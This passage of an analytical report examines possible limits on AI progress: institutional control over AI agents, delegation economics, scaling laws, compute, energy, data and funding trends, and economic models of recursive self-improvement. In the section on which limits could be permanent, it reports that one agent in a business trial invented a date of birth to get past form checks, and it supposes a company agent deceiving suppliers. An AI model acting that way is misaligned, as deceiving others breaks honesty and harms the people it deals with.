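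On this view, people and institutions decide what an AI system may own, sign and command. A bank decides who can open an account, a court decides whose contracts it will enforce, and a company decides who can give orders to its staff. Claudius could not pay a supplier without asking a person, however good its plan was. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of the essay, summarises the essay's forecast that control will stay mainly with people and organisations and that overseeing AI will become a growing part of people's jobs.

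Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to hand over control slowly where mistakes are dangerous. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, quotes their example of software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms.

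This argument shows that ability and control do not always go together, so inferring one from the other can be mistaken. It does not establish any limit on ability. Its comparison also differs from this report's, since a machine could outperform every expert who works without AI and still do no better than an expert who uses it.

### Competition and delegation

Institutions can change what they allow AI systems to do, and competition gives them a reason to. Suppose an agent at a delivery company makes 1,000 decisions a day, and each takes a manager five minutes to check. Checking them all takes about 83 hours, a full day's work for about ten people. A rival that checks one decision in a hundred needs only 50 minutes. If the agent's mistakes cost little, the rival can charge less and take the first company's customers.

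Checking a decision is worth the money only if

p × L > c

where p is the chance that the check prevents a mistake, L is the loss from that mistake and c is the cost of the check. With a 1 percent chance of preventing a $200 mistake, a check saves $2 on average, so an owner who pays $5 for it would do better to stop. If the mistake would cost $100,000, the same check saves $1,000. Owners should therefore delegate routine purchases long before they delegate the choice of a factory site, and they will delegate more as p falls. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's point about dangerous work, but it makes the boundary a moving one.

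The owner's calculation leaves out harm to other people. A company might gain from an agent that deceives suppliers as long as nobody catches it, so competition could also lead owners to delegate too much. Liability laws can change this by making the owner pay for the harm.

Anthropic concluded from its first shop that AI managers don't have to be perfect to be adopted, only competitive with people at a lower cost. Andon Labs now offers Pion, a product that owners can put in charge of a whole company, with access to its email, telephone and bank account. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* interprets Narayanan as expecting AI to take over most of a chief executive's decisions, though its author is unsure of this reading. If so, people might keep the legal power to decide but nearly always accept the AI's proposals.

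Luna, an AI that manages a San Francisco store, has formal authority over its staff but not full control of them. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that Luna recommended dismissing an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and that people reviewed the decision before carrying it out. The review mattered because Luna was unreliable. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that it had forgotten the lateness policy it wrote itself. Staff do not always comply with Luna either, and one clerk sometimes ignores its requests because he does not want to leave the sales floor.

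### Factories, materials and time

An agent with full legal authority would still need machines, raw materials and time. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), an essay by JS Denain and Anson Ho, examines the prediction that AI would invent and build radically new technologies within a year or two of taking over AI research. The prediction depends on the assumption that a shortage of skilled workers is the main obstacle to such technologies. Denain and Ho think AI might well improve very quickly once it automates AI research, but they say hardly anyone has studied how hard the technologies are to build.

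They propose choosing one technology, specifying the number of AI workers and the equipment those workers control, and estimating how long the project would take. They know of only one public study of this kind. In it, Damon Binder designed a simple solar power system for an economy with plenty of robot labour and found that its capacity could double within weeks.

Growing a thousandfold takes about ten doublings, which is 60 weeks if each takes six weeks and 50 years if each takes five years. Binder's result depends on robots that can do the construction, and today's robots fail at most household tasks. Denain and Ho therefore identify an unanswered question about speed and do not claim to have found a limit.

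Growth of this kind must eventually stop on Earth. The sunlight reaching the planet carries roughly 9,000 times as much power as people now use, so solar power could double at most about 13 times from the current level of human power use. That ceiling is permanent for anyone who stays on Earth, but it is very high and applies to human organisations too.

### Which limits could be permanent

A machine may fail to gain resources because it lacks skill, permission or equipment. One way to find out which is to change one and see whether results improve. *Make Me a Million-Bench* gave its agents bank accounts and debit cards, which Claudius never had, but every business still lost money, so lack of permission to spend was not the main obstacle. Some barriers remained. Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf and asked for human help 21 times, while Fable would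 not enter a false date of birth on a form. Gemini 4 Neon twice made up a date of birth and got past such barriers more often, but it lost the most money.

Limits set by law last only as long as governments keep and enforce them. A ban on AI systems owning companies could hold for decades, but to be permanent it would have to survive every future legislature. It would also have to stop people from owning companies on paper while an AI system ran them. Even then, it would limit what AI systems control, but their skill at planning or judging explanations could keep improving.

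Shortages of factories and robots are temporary unless something prevents anyone from building more. Limits on energy and materials can be permanent, but they give people no lasting advantage over machines. People would keep a permanent advantage in skill only if machines hit a hard ceiling below the best human managers, and the trials so far give little reason to expect one. AI agents still run businesses badly in these trials, but the methods they use have produced better results within months.

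## Measured trends in computing power, data, energy and methods

AI agents have improved quickly while developers put more chips, electricity, text and money into them each year. None of these inputs can grow at recent rates forever. If larger inputs were the only source of progress, capability would stop rising when the inputs stopped growing. Better methods get more out of the same inputs, but researchers also need computing power to find those methods.

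### Scaling laws and their exponents

Researchers usually measure a language model's error by its loss. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the words "I really like", the model assigns a probability to "chocolate" as the next token. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to each correct token, averaged over every token in a text. A model that gave each correct token a probability of 50 percent would have a loss of 0.69, while a probability of 90 percent would reduce the loss to 0.11.

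In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that loss fell in proportion to C^(−0.05), where C is training compute. At that rate, ten times as much compute cuts the loss by about 11 percent, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute.

Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained on. Their formula in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) treats size and data separately:

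loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and D is the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes. DeepMind's Chinchilla model had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the formula predicts a loss of about 1.94, of which only 0.25 is reducible. Ten times the compute, divided evenly between a larger model and more text, would cut the reducible part by 29 percent but the total by less than 4 percent. Halving the reducible part would take about a hundred times the compute.

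Under the later law, the reducible error shrinks much faster than an exponent of 0.05 suggests, but there is less of it. Both laws describe how well a model predicts text, so neither sets a limit on ability.

### How a small fall in loss can bring a large gain

Loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens are either easy to guess or impossible to predict. Suppose one token in a hundred depends on reasoning, such as the answer to a sum. A model that raises its probability for those tokens from 10 to 90 percent has gone from usually failing to usually succeeding, yet its average loss falls by only 0.022.

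The loss of OpenAI's models fell by about that much each year before 2026. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's internal measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The measurements cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that it had kept out of training, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has since fallen by 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. GPT-4's loss was about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, according to *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026). The later model, which settles open problems, has a loss one sixth lower than that of GPT-4, which could barely solve disguised block puzzles.

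Not all of that gain came from lower loss. These figures describe models after pretraining, the stage in which they learn to predict text, and before reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their scores on a capability index as 127 and 149, and attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Pretraining loss alone would have shown a plateau in 2025, even though models were learning to reason at length and time horizons kept doubling.

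Raschka reads the new data as evidence that pretraining has not levelled off. The sharp bend in 2026 is less certain. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact and that OpenAI admits its test sample is small. The chart also plots loss against date rather than compute, so it does not show whether larger runs or better methods caused the fall. Nobody knows the floor for this sample, so nobody can calculate how much reducible error is left. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) reports that Pachocki himself lists the unknown floor as a drawback.

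### Chips

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Epoch AI compares this with roughly sixfold growth in 2023, when companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100 after the release of ChatGPT. Growth in the supply of new computing power has therefore already slowed, without a matching slowdown in AI progress. Signs of a further slowdown since 2024 are not statistically significant and may reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

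These figures are for sales, and total computing power can grow even if sales do not. If sales have grown 2.5-fold a year and a chip lasts five years, the chips now in use amount to about 13 months of sales at the current rate. If sales stayed at that rate, the total would keep rising until it reached five years' worth of sales, between four and five times today's total.

The largest training runs can also grow faster than the total supply of computing power for a while. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI computing power in 2025. Taking over the rest would give them three to five times as much, but they could do so only once.

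Training runs are nearing an economic limit on their length. Epoch AI finds that developers have extended their longest runs by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, which accounts for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, because a developer who starts later with better chips and methods can overtake one who started earlier. On current trends, developers will reach nine months around 2027, with a 90 percent interval from 2025 to 2029. After that, they would need more chips per run to keep training compute growing at the same pace.

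Developers can partly replace training with computing at the time of use, by letting a model work longer on each problem. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) describes recent models that keep improving when they spend far more computing on a task than they ever did in training. This postpones the need for larger training runs, but the longer reasoning also needs chips. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Better hardware and software for running agents helped that capacity grow 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

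### Electricity

American AI data centres had a capacity of about 5 gigawatts in 2025. Running at full capacity all year, they would use slightly less electricity than New York City. *AI is going to run out of power* (Horton, 2026) cites a projection of 50 gigawatts by 2030. If capacity kept growing at that rate, 58 percent a year, it would reach 500 gigawatts by 2035. Running at that level all year would take more electricity than all American customers buy today.

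Equipment is likely to run short well before fuel or sunlight. Horton, who worked on energy policy for the UK government, reports waits of more than five years for large gas turbines and at least five for high-voltage transformers. Builders had started work on only a third of the 12 gigawatts of data-centre campuses planned for 2026. Solar panels and batteries are quick to make, and their advocates propose private networks that bypass the grid. Horton thinks this could work for a 100-megawatt site but not for one of several gigawatts, because a network that large needs the same made-to-order transformers.

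Manufacturers could build more transformers, but the last boom in demand ended in a bust. American utilities added more than 200 gigawatts of power plants between 2000 and 2005. Demand then disappeared, and ABB, one of the largest transformer makers, closed factories and cut a tenth of its transformer staff. A manufacturer that expects AI demand to collapse in the same way has good reason not to expand. The shortage is therefore partly due to doubt about future demand, and buyers could ease it by committing to orders years ahead.

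More efficient chips need less power for the same amount of computing. Epoch AI reports that the record for computing capacity at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Its *AI data centers* gives a doubling time of ten months for the record in power capacity. These rates imply that computing per watt grows by about 40 percent a year. If the power supply stopped growing, computing could continue to grow at roughly that rate until chips approached the limit of present technology, which Ho and colleagues put at about 200 times the efficiency of an H100.

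Horton sees three possible outcomes: companies invest in power early enough, America decides not to prioritize training more capable models, or scaling slows without anyone choosing it. None of these would be a ceiling on capability. All three concern the United States, and other countries could build even if Americans do not.

### Human-written text

Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI* cites the group's estimate that there are 300 trillion tokens of high-quality text, which developers would use up between 2026 and 2032. How soon this limit matters depends on how developers use the text. Hoffmann and colleagues' result implies training on about 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, a model trained on all 300 trillion tokens would have 15 trillion parameters and need about 3 × 10²⁸ operations, nearly 300 times as many as a 10²⁶-operation run.

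But most developers want smaller models, which are cheaper to run, so they train them on far more text than this rule recommends. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, put the excess at up to a hundredfold. At a hundred times the recommended number of tokens per parameter, the whole stock of text would be enough for a training run of only about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, close to the scale of the largest runs today. Developers could then go back to larger models or reuse text, though reused text works less well than new text.

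Patel and Han also tested how much progress has come from data. They took the best public training text and the best public model design from various years between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on different combinations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. By 2025, better text had made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs 3.7 times. Most of the gain came from collecting more of the web and filtering it more carefully, which can't continue indefinitely with a fixed stock of text. If artificial text turned out to be a poor substitute, the main source of progress in pretraining would stall, though Patel and Han have no particular reason to expect this.

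Their experiment used at most 10¹⁹ operations, about ten million times fewer than a run of 10²⁶. Filtering may matter less for large models, because they can learn from poor text that would waste a small model's limited capacity. Patel and Han add that many new designs were valuable because they made very large training runs possible, a benefit that tests on small models cannot detect.

Reinforcement learning is another way around the shortage, because a program that checks proofs or runs code can supply feedback without new human text. People also learn from far fewer words than large models do. On common estimates, a child encounters around 100 million words by adolescence, less than a hundred-thousandth of what a large model is trained on. Children have other senses and an evolved brain, so the comparison does not show how to build a better learner, but it is evidence that high ability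 does not require trillions of words.

### Money

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI estimates that this spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. If Anthropic's spending kept growing fourfold a year from an annual rate of $40 billion, it would reach about $2.6 trillion in three years and exceed the output of the world economy within six. So this growth rate must fall soon, even if AI earns enormous profits.

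Investors may stop funding data centres earlier. Horton puts spending on them at $800 billion a year. Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which publishes an expert assessment every five years, found in November 2026 that this investment does not yet show up in economic statistics or companies' returns. It concluded that "AI is not yet paying its way" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Stanford AI100 report*).

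If investors withdrew, developers would have to rely on revenue from customers. That could cut research severely, but the chips already installed would work for several more years, and the published methods would remain available. A fall in spending would also make cheaper methods more valuable. Money is the input most likely to shrink suddenly, but governments or new investors could restore it more quickly than any other input.

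### What slower compute growth would delay

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how much a shortage of computing would hold back AI agents. Their model has two parts. An agent's time horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithmic efficiency, A, improves according to

dA/dt = k × A^(1−β) × E^λ

where E is the computing power that researchers use for experiments, and k, β and λ are positive constants. A larger β means that good ideas become harder to find as methods improve. When E grows at a steady percentage rate, A eventually does too, at λ/β times that rate. A slowdown in computing therefore has a double effect, since training runs grow more slowly and so does the efficiency of each run.

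Time horizons and OpenAI's computing power both grew at roughly constant rates up to 2025. Under the model, the two growth rates are therefore proportional. If computing power grows at half its former rate, time horizons take twice as long to double.

To test part of this, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family share their methods, so differences between them mostly reflect compute. On logarithmic scales, time horizon rose with compute in a nearly straight line, with about the same slope in both families. The line flattened slightly for the largest models, perhaps because the larger Llama models had no more training text than the small ones. The three researchers acknowledge that two families are not much evidence.

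They then used OpenAI's own spending forecast, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Agents would reach a one-month time horizon at 50 percent reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80 percent reliability, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them takes place after the slowdown.

Recent progress has made the projected dates obsolete. By November 2026 the best agents had a horizon of about one working week, two doublings short of a working month. At the recent rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, they would reach a month in mid-2027. Horizons now double about twice as fast as they did before 2025, but the figures for chip sales and OpenAI's spending give no sign that the growth of computing doubled too, which counts against strict proportionality between the two.

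The most likely reason is that Whitfill and colleagues' equation leaves out the work of researchers, whether people or AI, an assumption they state openly. Better researchers therefore cannot speed up progress in their model. METR expected a milder effect. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) predicts that limits on compute will slow the growth of time horizons somewhat, but that developers will partly make up for it by investing more in algorithms.

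### How fast methods improve

Estimates of algorithmic efficiency differ widely. The table uses figures collected in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), and the last column shows what each rate would amount to if it lasted five years.

| What the estimate covers | Gain in one year | Gain in five years |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models | 1.5-fold | 8-fold |
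| Pretraining, largest models | 2.5-fold | about 100-fold |
| Pretraining, estimate from 2024 | 3-fold | about 240-fold |
| All stages of training, estimate from 2025 | 3.5-fold | about 530-fold |
| All stages of training, estimate from 2026 | 10-fold | 100,000-fold |

The estimates differ partly because they count different things. The lower figures leave out reinforcement learning, which has produced much of the recent progress. The estimates also depend on knowing how much compute developers used, which developers have rarely disclosed since 2024. An outsider who overestimates the compute behind a new model will underestimate the improvement in methods.

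The estimate of threefold growth comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which fitted a scaling law to published models. In that analysis, better methods mostly had the same effect as more compute and hardly changed the scaling exponents. If so, new methods would bring the same gain at every scale, and returns to compute would diminish as steeply as before.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) argues that much of the gain depends on scale. The two pretraining estimates in the table that differ between small and large models come from this paper. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates the idea with invented numbers. Mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token, might make training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and 4 times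 as efficient at 10²⁵. A developer limited to 10²⁰ operations would gain 10 percent and might not think the design worth adopting.

These two findings are hard to reconcile, because an advantage that grows with compute should change the exponent. One possible explanation is that newer models have nearly always been larger too, which makes it hard to separate the effects of date and scale by fitting a formula to past models. Gundlach and colleagues avoid this problem by treating efficiency at different scales separately.

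If they are right, a shortage of chips would also slow the improvement of methods. Researchers would never run some known methods at the scale where they become useful, and would fail to discover others. Henry Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago's XLab, reports that the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and confirm. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that exponential progress may be more fragile than people assume.

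The best evidence on the other side comes from Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) states that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. He also states that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that were the most capable available at the time. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, notes that Anthropic later confirmed that this figure includes reinforcement learning. A commenter there points out that the largest models may have used more, since Kaplan's claim covers only "most" models.

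Capability can rise quickly without larger training runs, at least for a year or so, but improving methods may still require more computing. According to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite, final training runs took only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and experiments took the rest. Anthropic's total spending on computing was also growing fourfold a year while its training runs stayed moderate in size. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If Anthropic published how much of its computing went into experiments each year, outsiders could check whether capability gains tracked that amount.

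### Two Stanford reports

The AI100 report, as Constantin describes it, attributes the main advances of the past five years to ever more compute and data, but says that new high-quality data is running short and the compute for leading models costs too much. Its panel, chaired by the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, expects the next advances to come from smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason.

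The AI Index, from the Stanford institute that also runs AI100, gives a more favourable impression because it focuses on what models can do. Its 2026 edition reports that they outperform human experts on graduate-level science questions. Other measures of results show progress speeding up. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's thread that began in 2024, examines the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The best score began to rise about twice as fast in the second half of 2024, when reasoning models appeared.

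The two Stanford reports are compatible, because results can improve while one input becomes scarce if something else replaces it. The AI100 panel names the replacements it expects, and reasoning models already use two of them, a new training method and more time spent on each answer. The panel's claim amounts to a ceiling on one method, training ever larger models on ever more human text.

Even that narrower claim looks less secure now than when the report appeared. OpenAI's loss measurements, published twelve days later, show pretraining improving faster than at any time since 2022. If better methods caused the improvement, the panel could still be right about the cost of scaling. The report also warns that it will be out of date by the time anyone reads it.

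The faster progress of recent years may not continue. nostalgebraist finds that progress sped up only once at each of two companies, at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic in late 2025, and suspects that both speed-ups came from adopting large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. A single change of method can speed up progress once without causing later speed-ups, and its effect may fade when developers have used up the easiest gains.

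### If every input stopped growing

If the world's computing power, electricity for AI, supply of text, research staff and budgets all stayed at today's levels, a constant amount of experimentation would still improve methods every year in the equation behind Whitfill and colleagues' rule. The rule makes the growth of the time horizon proportional to the growth of computing, but it describes a long-run percentage rate, so zero growth in computing does not mean that progress stops.

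For example, if β equals 1, a fixed research effort adds the same amount to efficiency each year. Suppose efficiency was tripling every year before the freeze. The first tripling after the freeze would take about 1.8 years, the second 5.5 years and the third 16 years, each three times as long as the last. After about 24 years, efficiency would be 27 times its starting level, a gain that used to take three years. A larger β would make the slowdown more severe, but efficiency would still rise without limit for any finite β.

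Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern "fizzling out". Progress would keep slowing indefinitely, and after a few decades this would be hard to distinguish from a permanent stall. The pattern assumes that research effort stays constant, but AI systems that take over research could increase that effort without more staff or chips. Economists have built models of this feedback.

For progress to stop completely, methods would also have to reach a ceiling. Some parts of the process clearly have one. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the low-level programs that run calculations on a chip. If these programs already use half of the chip's theoretical speed, nobody can make them more than twice as fast. Other parts have improved by several orders of magnitude. The time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell about 700-fold in seven years through better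 algorithms alone. Reaching any given ability must take some minimum amount of computing, but nobody has calculated that minimum, and the trends show no sign that developers are close to it.

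## Economic models of when progress fades or stops

In economists' standard model of research, progress keeps slowing if effort stays constant. The model also gives an exact condition for progress to stop permanently. Newer versions add AI as a researcher, and the main dispute is whether progress would then speed up by itself or only fade more gradually.

### Ideas that get harder to find

The economist Charles Jones proposed the standard model in 1995. In a simple form, it is

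dA/dt = R × A^(1−β)

where A is the stock of ideas, R is the research effort per year, and β again measures how fast ideas get harder to find. For AI, A can stand for algorithmic efficiency, as in Whitfill and colleagues' equation. If β is 0, a given effort always raises the stock by the same percentage. If β is 1, it adds the same amount every year, which is a smaller and smaller percentage of a growing stock. If β is above 1, even the yearly amount shrinks.

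Nicholas Bloom and colleagues measured this effect in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from the early 1970s to 2014, a roughly three-million-fold increase, but by 2014 each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers. In the model, growth stays at a steady percentage only if research effort rises as fast as A^β, so β for chips is about 0.2.

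Bloom and colleagues estimate that β is about 3 for the productivity of a whole economy. At that value, an economy that doubled its productivity would need eight times as much research to keep growing at the same percentage rate. The chip industry would need only about 15 percent more research after each doubling.

To see what happens under any level of effort, multiply both sides of the equation by β × A^(β−1). The left side becomes the rate of change of A^β and the right side becomes β × R. Adding up over time gives, for any β above zero,

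A^β = A₀^β + β × (total effort so far)

where A₀ is the starting stock. The stock therefore depends only on how much research people have done in total, and the timing makes no difference.

Suppose β is 1, the starting stock is 1 and effort is 0.5 a year. After a century the stock is 1 + 0.5 × 100 = 51. It grows by 50 percent in the first year and by about 1 percent in the last. With a β of 3, the same effort raises the stock only to about 5.3 after a century. But in both cases cumulative effort grows without limit, so the stock eventually passes any level.

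### The condition for a permanent stall

In this model, the stock of ideas levels off only if total effort over all future time is finite. If effort starts at 0.5 a year and falls by 5 percent a year, total effort is 0.5 / 0.05 = 10. With a β of 1 and a starting stock of 1, the stock rises toward a ceiling of 1 + 10 = 11, reaching 10.9 after a century.

Effort that falls towards zero does not put a ceiling on the stock if it falls too slowly. Suppose effort in year t is 0.5 / (1 + t), so that it halves in the first year and falls to a hundredth of its initial level after 99 years. The stock is only 3.3 after a century and 7.9 after a million years, but it has no upper bound.

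Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, applied the condition to falling populations. Women in high-income countries have about 1.7 children on average, and a stable population needs slightly more than two. If people are the only source of ideas and their number falls by a constant percentage forever, total research effort is finite. Jones assumed that productivity now grows by 1 percent a year and that the population shrinks by 1 percent a year. With Bloom and colleagues' estimates, income per person would then level off at 60 to 90 percent above today's, and the stock of ideas would take 85 to 133 years to get halfway to its limit.

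The condition is very hard to meet for AI, because research effort includes computing power and the work of AI systems as well as people, and all of these would have to shrink for ever. Any lower limit on effort above zero, however small, breaks the condition. If effort fell by 5 percent a year but never below 0.01, the few remaining researchers would still add 1 to the stock every century, and there would be no ceiling. A shrinking human population also matters less if machines can do research without people.

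Jones mentions two ways a small population could do worse than this. In a model by the economist Paul Romer, people choose between research and other work, and if there are too few customers for new ideas, nobody chooses research. Societies can also lose knowledge. The economist Michael Kremer noted that the technology of Tasmania's isolated population declined over thousands of years, though he thought such losses probably mattered little for the world as a whole.

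Lost knowledge would produce a plateau even with constant effort. In the example with a β of 1 and effort of 0.5 a year, suppose that 1 percent of the stock of knowledge disappears every year. Growth stops when the stock reaches 50, because the 0.5 lost each year then equals the 0.5 discovered. AI methods exist as published papers and copied files, so steady losses on this scale are hard to imagine without a global catastrophe.

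### Adding AI as a researcher

Cunningham and colleagues extend Jones's model with a feedback loop. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps to find better algorithms. The strength of this loop can be written as a single number, φ, the percentage by which research effort rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 percent. The equation becomes

dA/dt = R₀ × A^(1−β+φ)

where R₀ is the effort at the start, when A is 1. What matters is whether φ is smaller or larger than β, that is, whether AI's help grows more slowly or faster than the difficulty of finding ideas. The table shows the stock of ideas for a β of 1 and a starting effort of 0.5 a year.

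| Strength of the loop (φ) | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (AI does not help) | 2.0 | 2.5 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 12 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 148 |
| 1.5 | 4.0 | 16 | infinite since year 4 |

When φ is below β, the percentage growth rate falls as the stock rises, and progress fades. When the two are equal, growth is exponential. When φ is above β, growth undergoes self-sustaining acceleration, meaning its rate keeps rising without extra people, chips or money from outside.

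No real quantity becomes infinite, so the last row only shows that the equation leaves something out, such as the time it takes to train and release a new model. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) includes this delay. If each gain leads to a gain twice as large in the next generation, and a generation takes six months, the gains can double at most once every six months, however fast the research within each generation becomes.

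### How strong the loop is now

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated how strong the loop would have to be. They used an estimate that algorithmic efficiency had been tripling every year while research staff and computing for experiments also roughly tripled. In Jones's model, equal growth in ideas and effort implies a β of 1.

On the Epoch Capabilities Index, tripling efficiency adds about seven points. For the growth rate to hold steady, those seven points must make AI useful enough to triple research effort, an increase of about 15 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so acceleration would sustain itself if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made Anthropic's research more than 15 percent more productive.

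To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI had made them four times as productive, which works out to about 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2 to 4 percent per point.

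A gain of 9 percent a point corresponds to a φ of about 0.56, a little over half of what self-sustaining acceleration requires. When φ is below that requirement, growth fades but does not halt. In the earlier example, constant outside effort raised the stock to 51 in a century. With a φ of 0.56, the same effort would raise it to more than 1,200, although yearly growth would fall from 50 percent to about 2 percent by then.

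The 15 percent threshold is uncertain. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, as the 2026 estimate suggests, and effort still only tripled, β would be about 0.5 and the threshold would drop to around 7 percent, so a gain of 9 percent would be enough. But research effort may also have more than tripled, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

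The gain per point has probably been rising too. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. An average over 16 points can therefore understate the gain from the latest points.

### Anthropic's faster progress

Later evidence suggests that AI is already speeding up AI research considerably. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining the company's data and interviewing staff, and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next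 year.

The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old speed, depending on the analysis, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also removed from the published version most of the evidence METR considered most informative, so outsiders cannot check the 80 percent figure.

If the doubling is real, AI must be speeding up researchers' own work by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out in steps:

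1. Capability depends on both methods and training compute. If only methods have sped up, they must be improving two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
2. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If these matter equally and the supply of computing for experiments has not sped up, labour must have become four to nine times as productive, the square of two to three.
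3. Faster progress also uses up easy ideas sooner, so by now the figure may be about ten.

Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly 12-fold gain. Cotra argues that if such gains keep compounding, a simple extrapolation predicts superintelligence within a year.

The doubling does not show that the loop can sustain itself, because Anthropic's staff and computing power were also growing. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, but self-sustaining acceleration would have to continue without any growth in compute. In Cotra's simple model, a tenfold gain in labour raises total research effort only about threefold (the square root of ten), less than the fourfold gain in the September estimate. The loop could still have crossed the threshold if much of that threefold gain came from the newest models.

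Burtsev similarly argues that researchers can't judge the strength of the loop from the speed of progress alone. A large budget can produce fast progress with a weak loop, and a loop that has just become strong enough may at first look like ordinary growth. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to measure how much each generation of AI helps to build the next, and how much harder the remaining problems have become.

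Data from one company can also miss part of the feedback loop. Suppose each of two companies turns a gain of 1 into a further gain of 0.7 for itself and 0.4 for its competitor, after allowing for the growing difficulty of research. Neither could sustain an acceleration alone, because 0.7 is less than 1. But if both gain 1, each gains 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 in the next round, so together they can sustain one.

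### Bottlenecks

A loop that is strong enough today may weaken as something AI cannot supply runs short. Suppose a research project takes ten days of thought and ten days of experiments. If AI does the thinking ten times as fast, the project takes 11 days instead of 20. Even infinitely fast thinking would only cut it to ten. At the start, making the thinking 1 percent faster speeds up the project by about 0.5 percent. Once the project takes 11 days, the same improvement speeds it up by less than 0.1 percent.

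Cunningham and colleagues consider several such shortages: data, human labour if AI lacks research judgement, and computing for experiments, for training and for running the AI researchers. Local opposition can cause some of these shortages, and it led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

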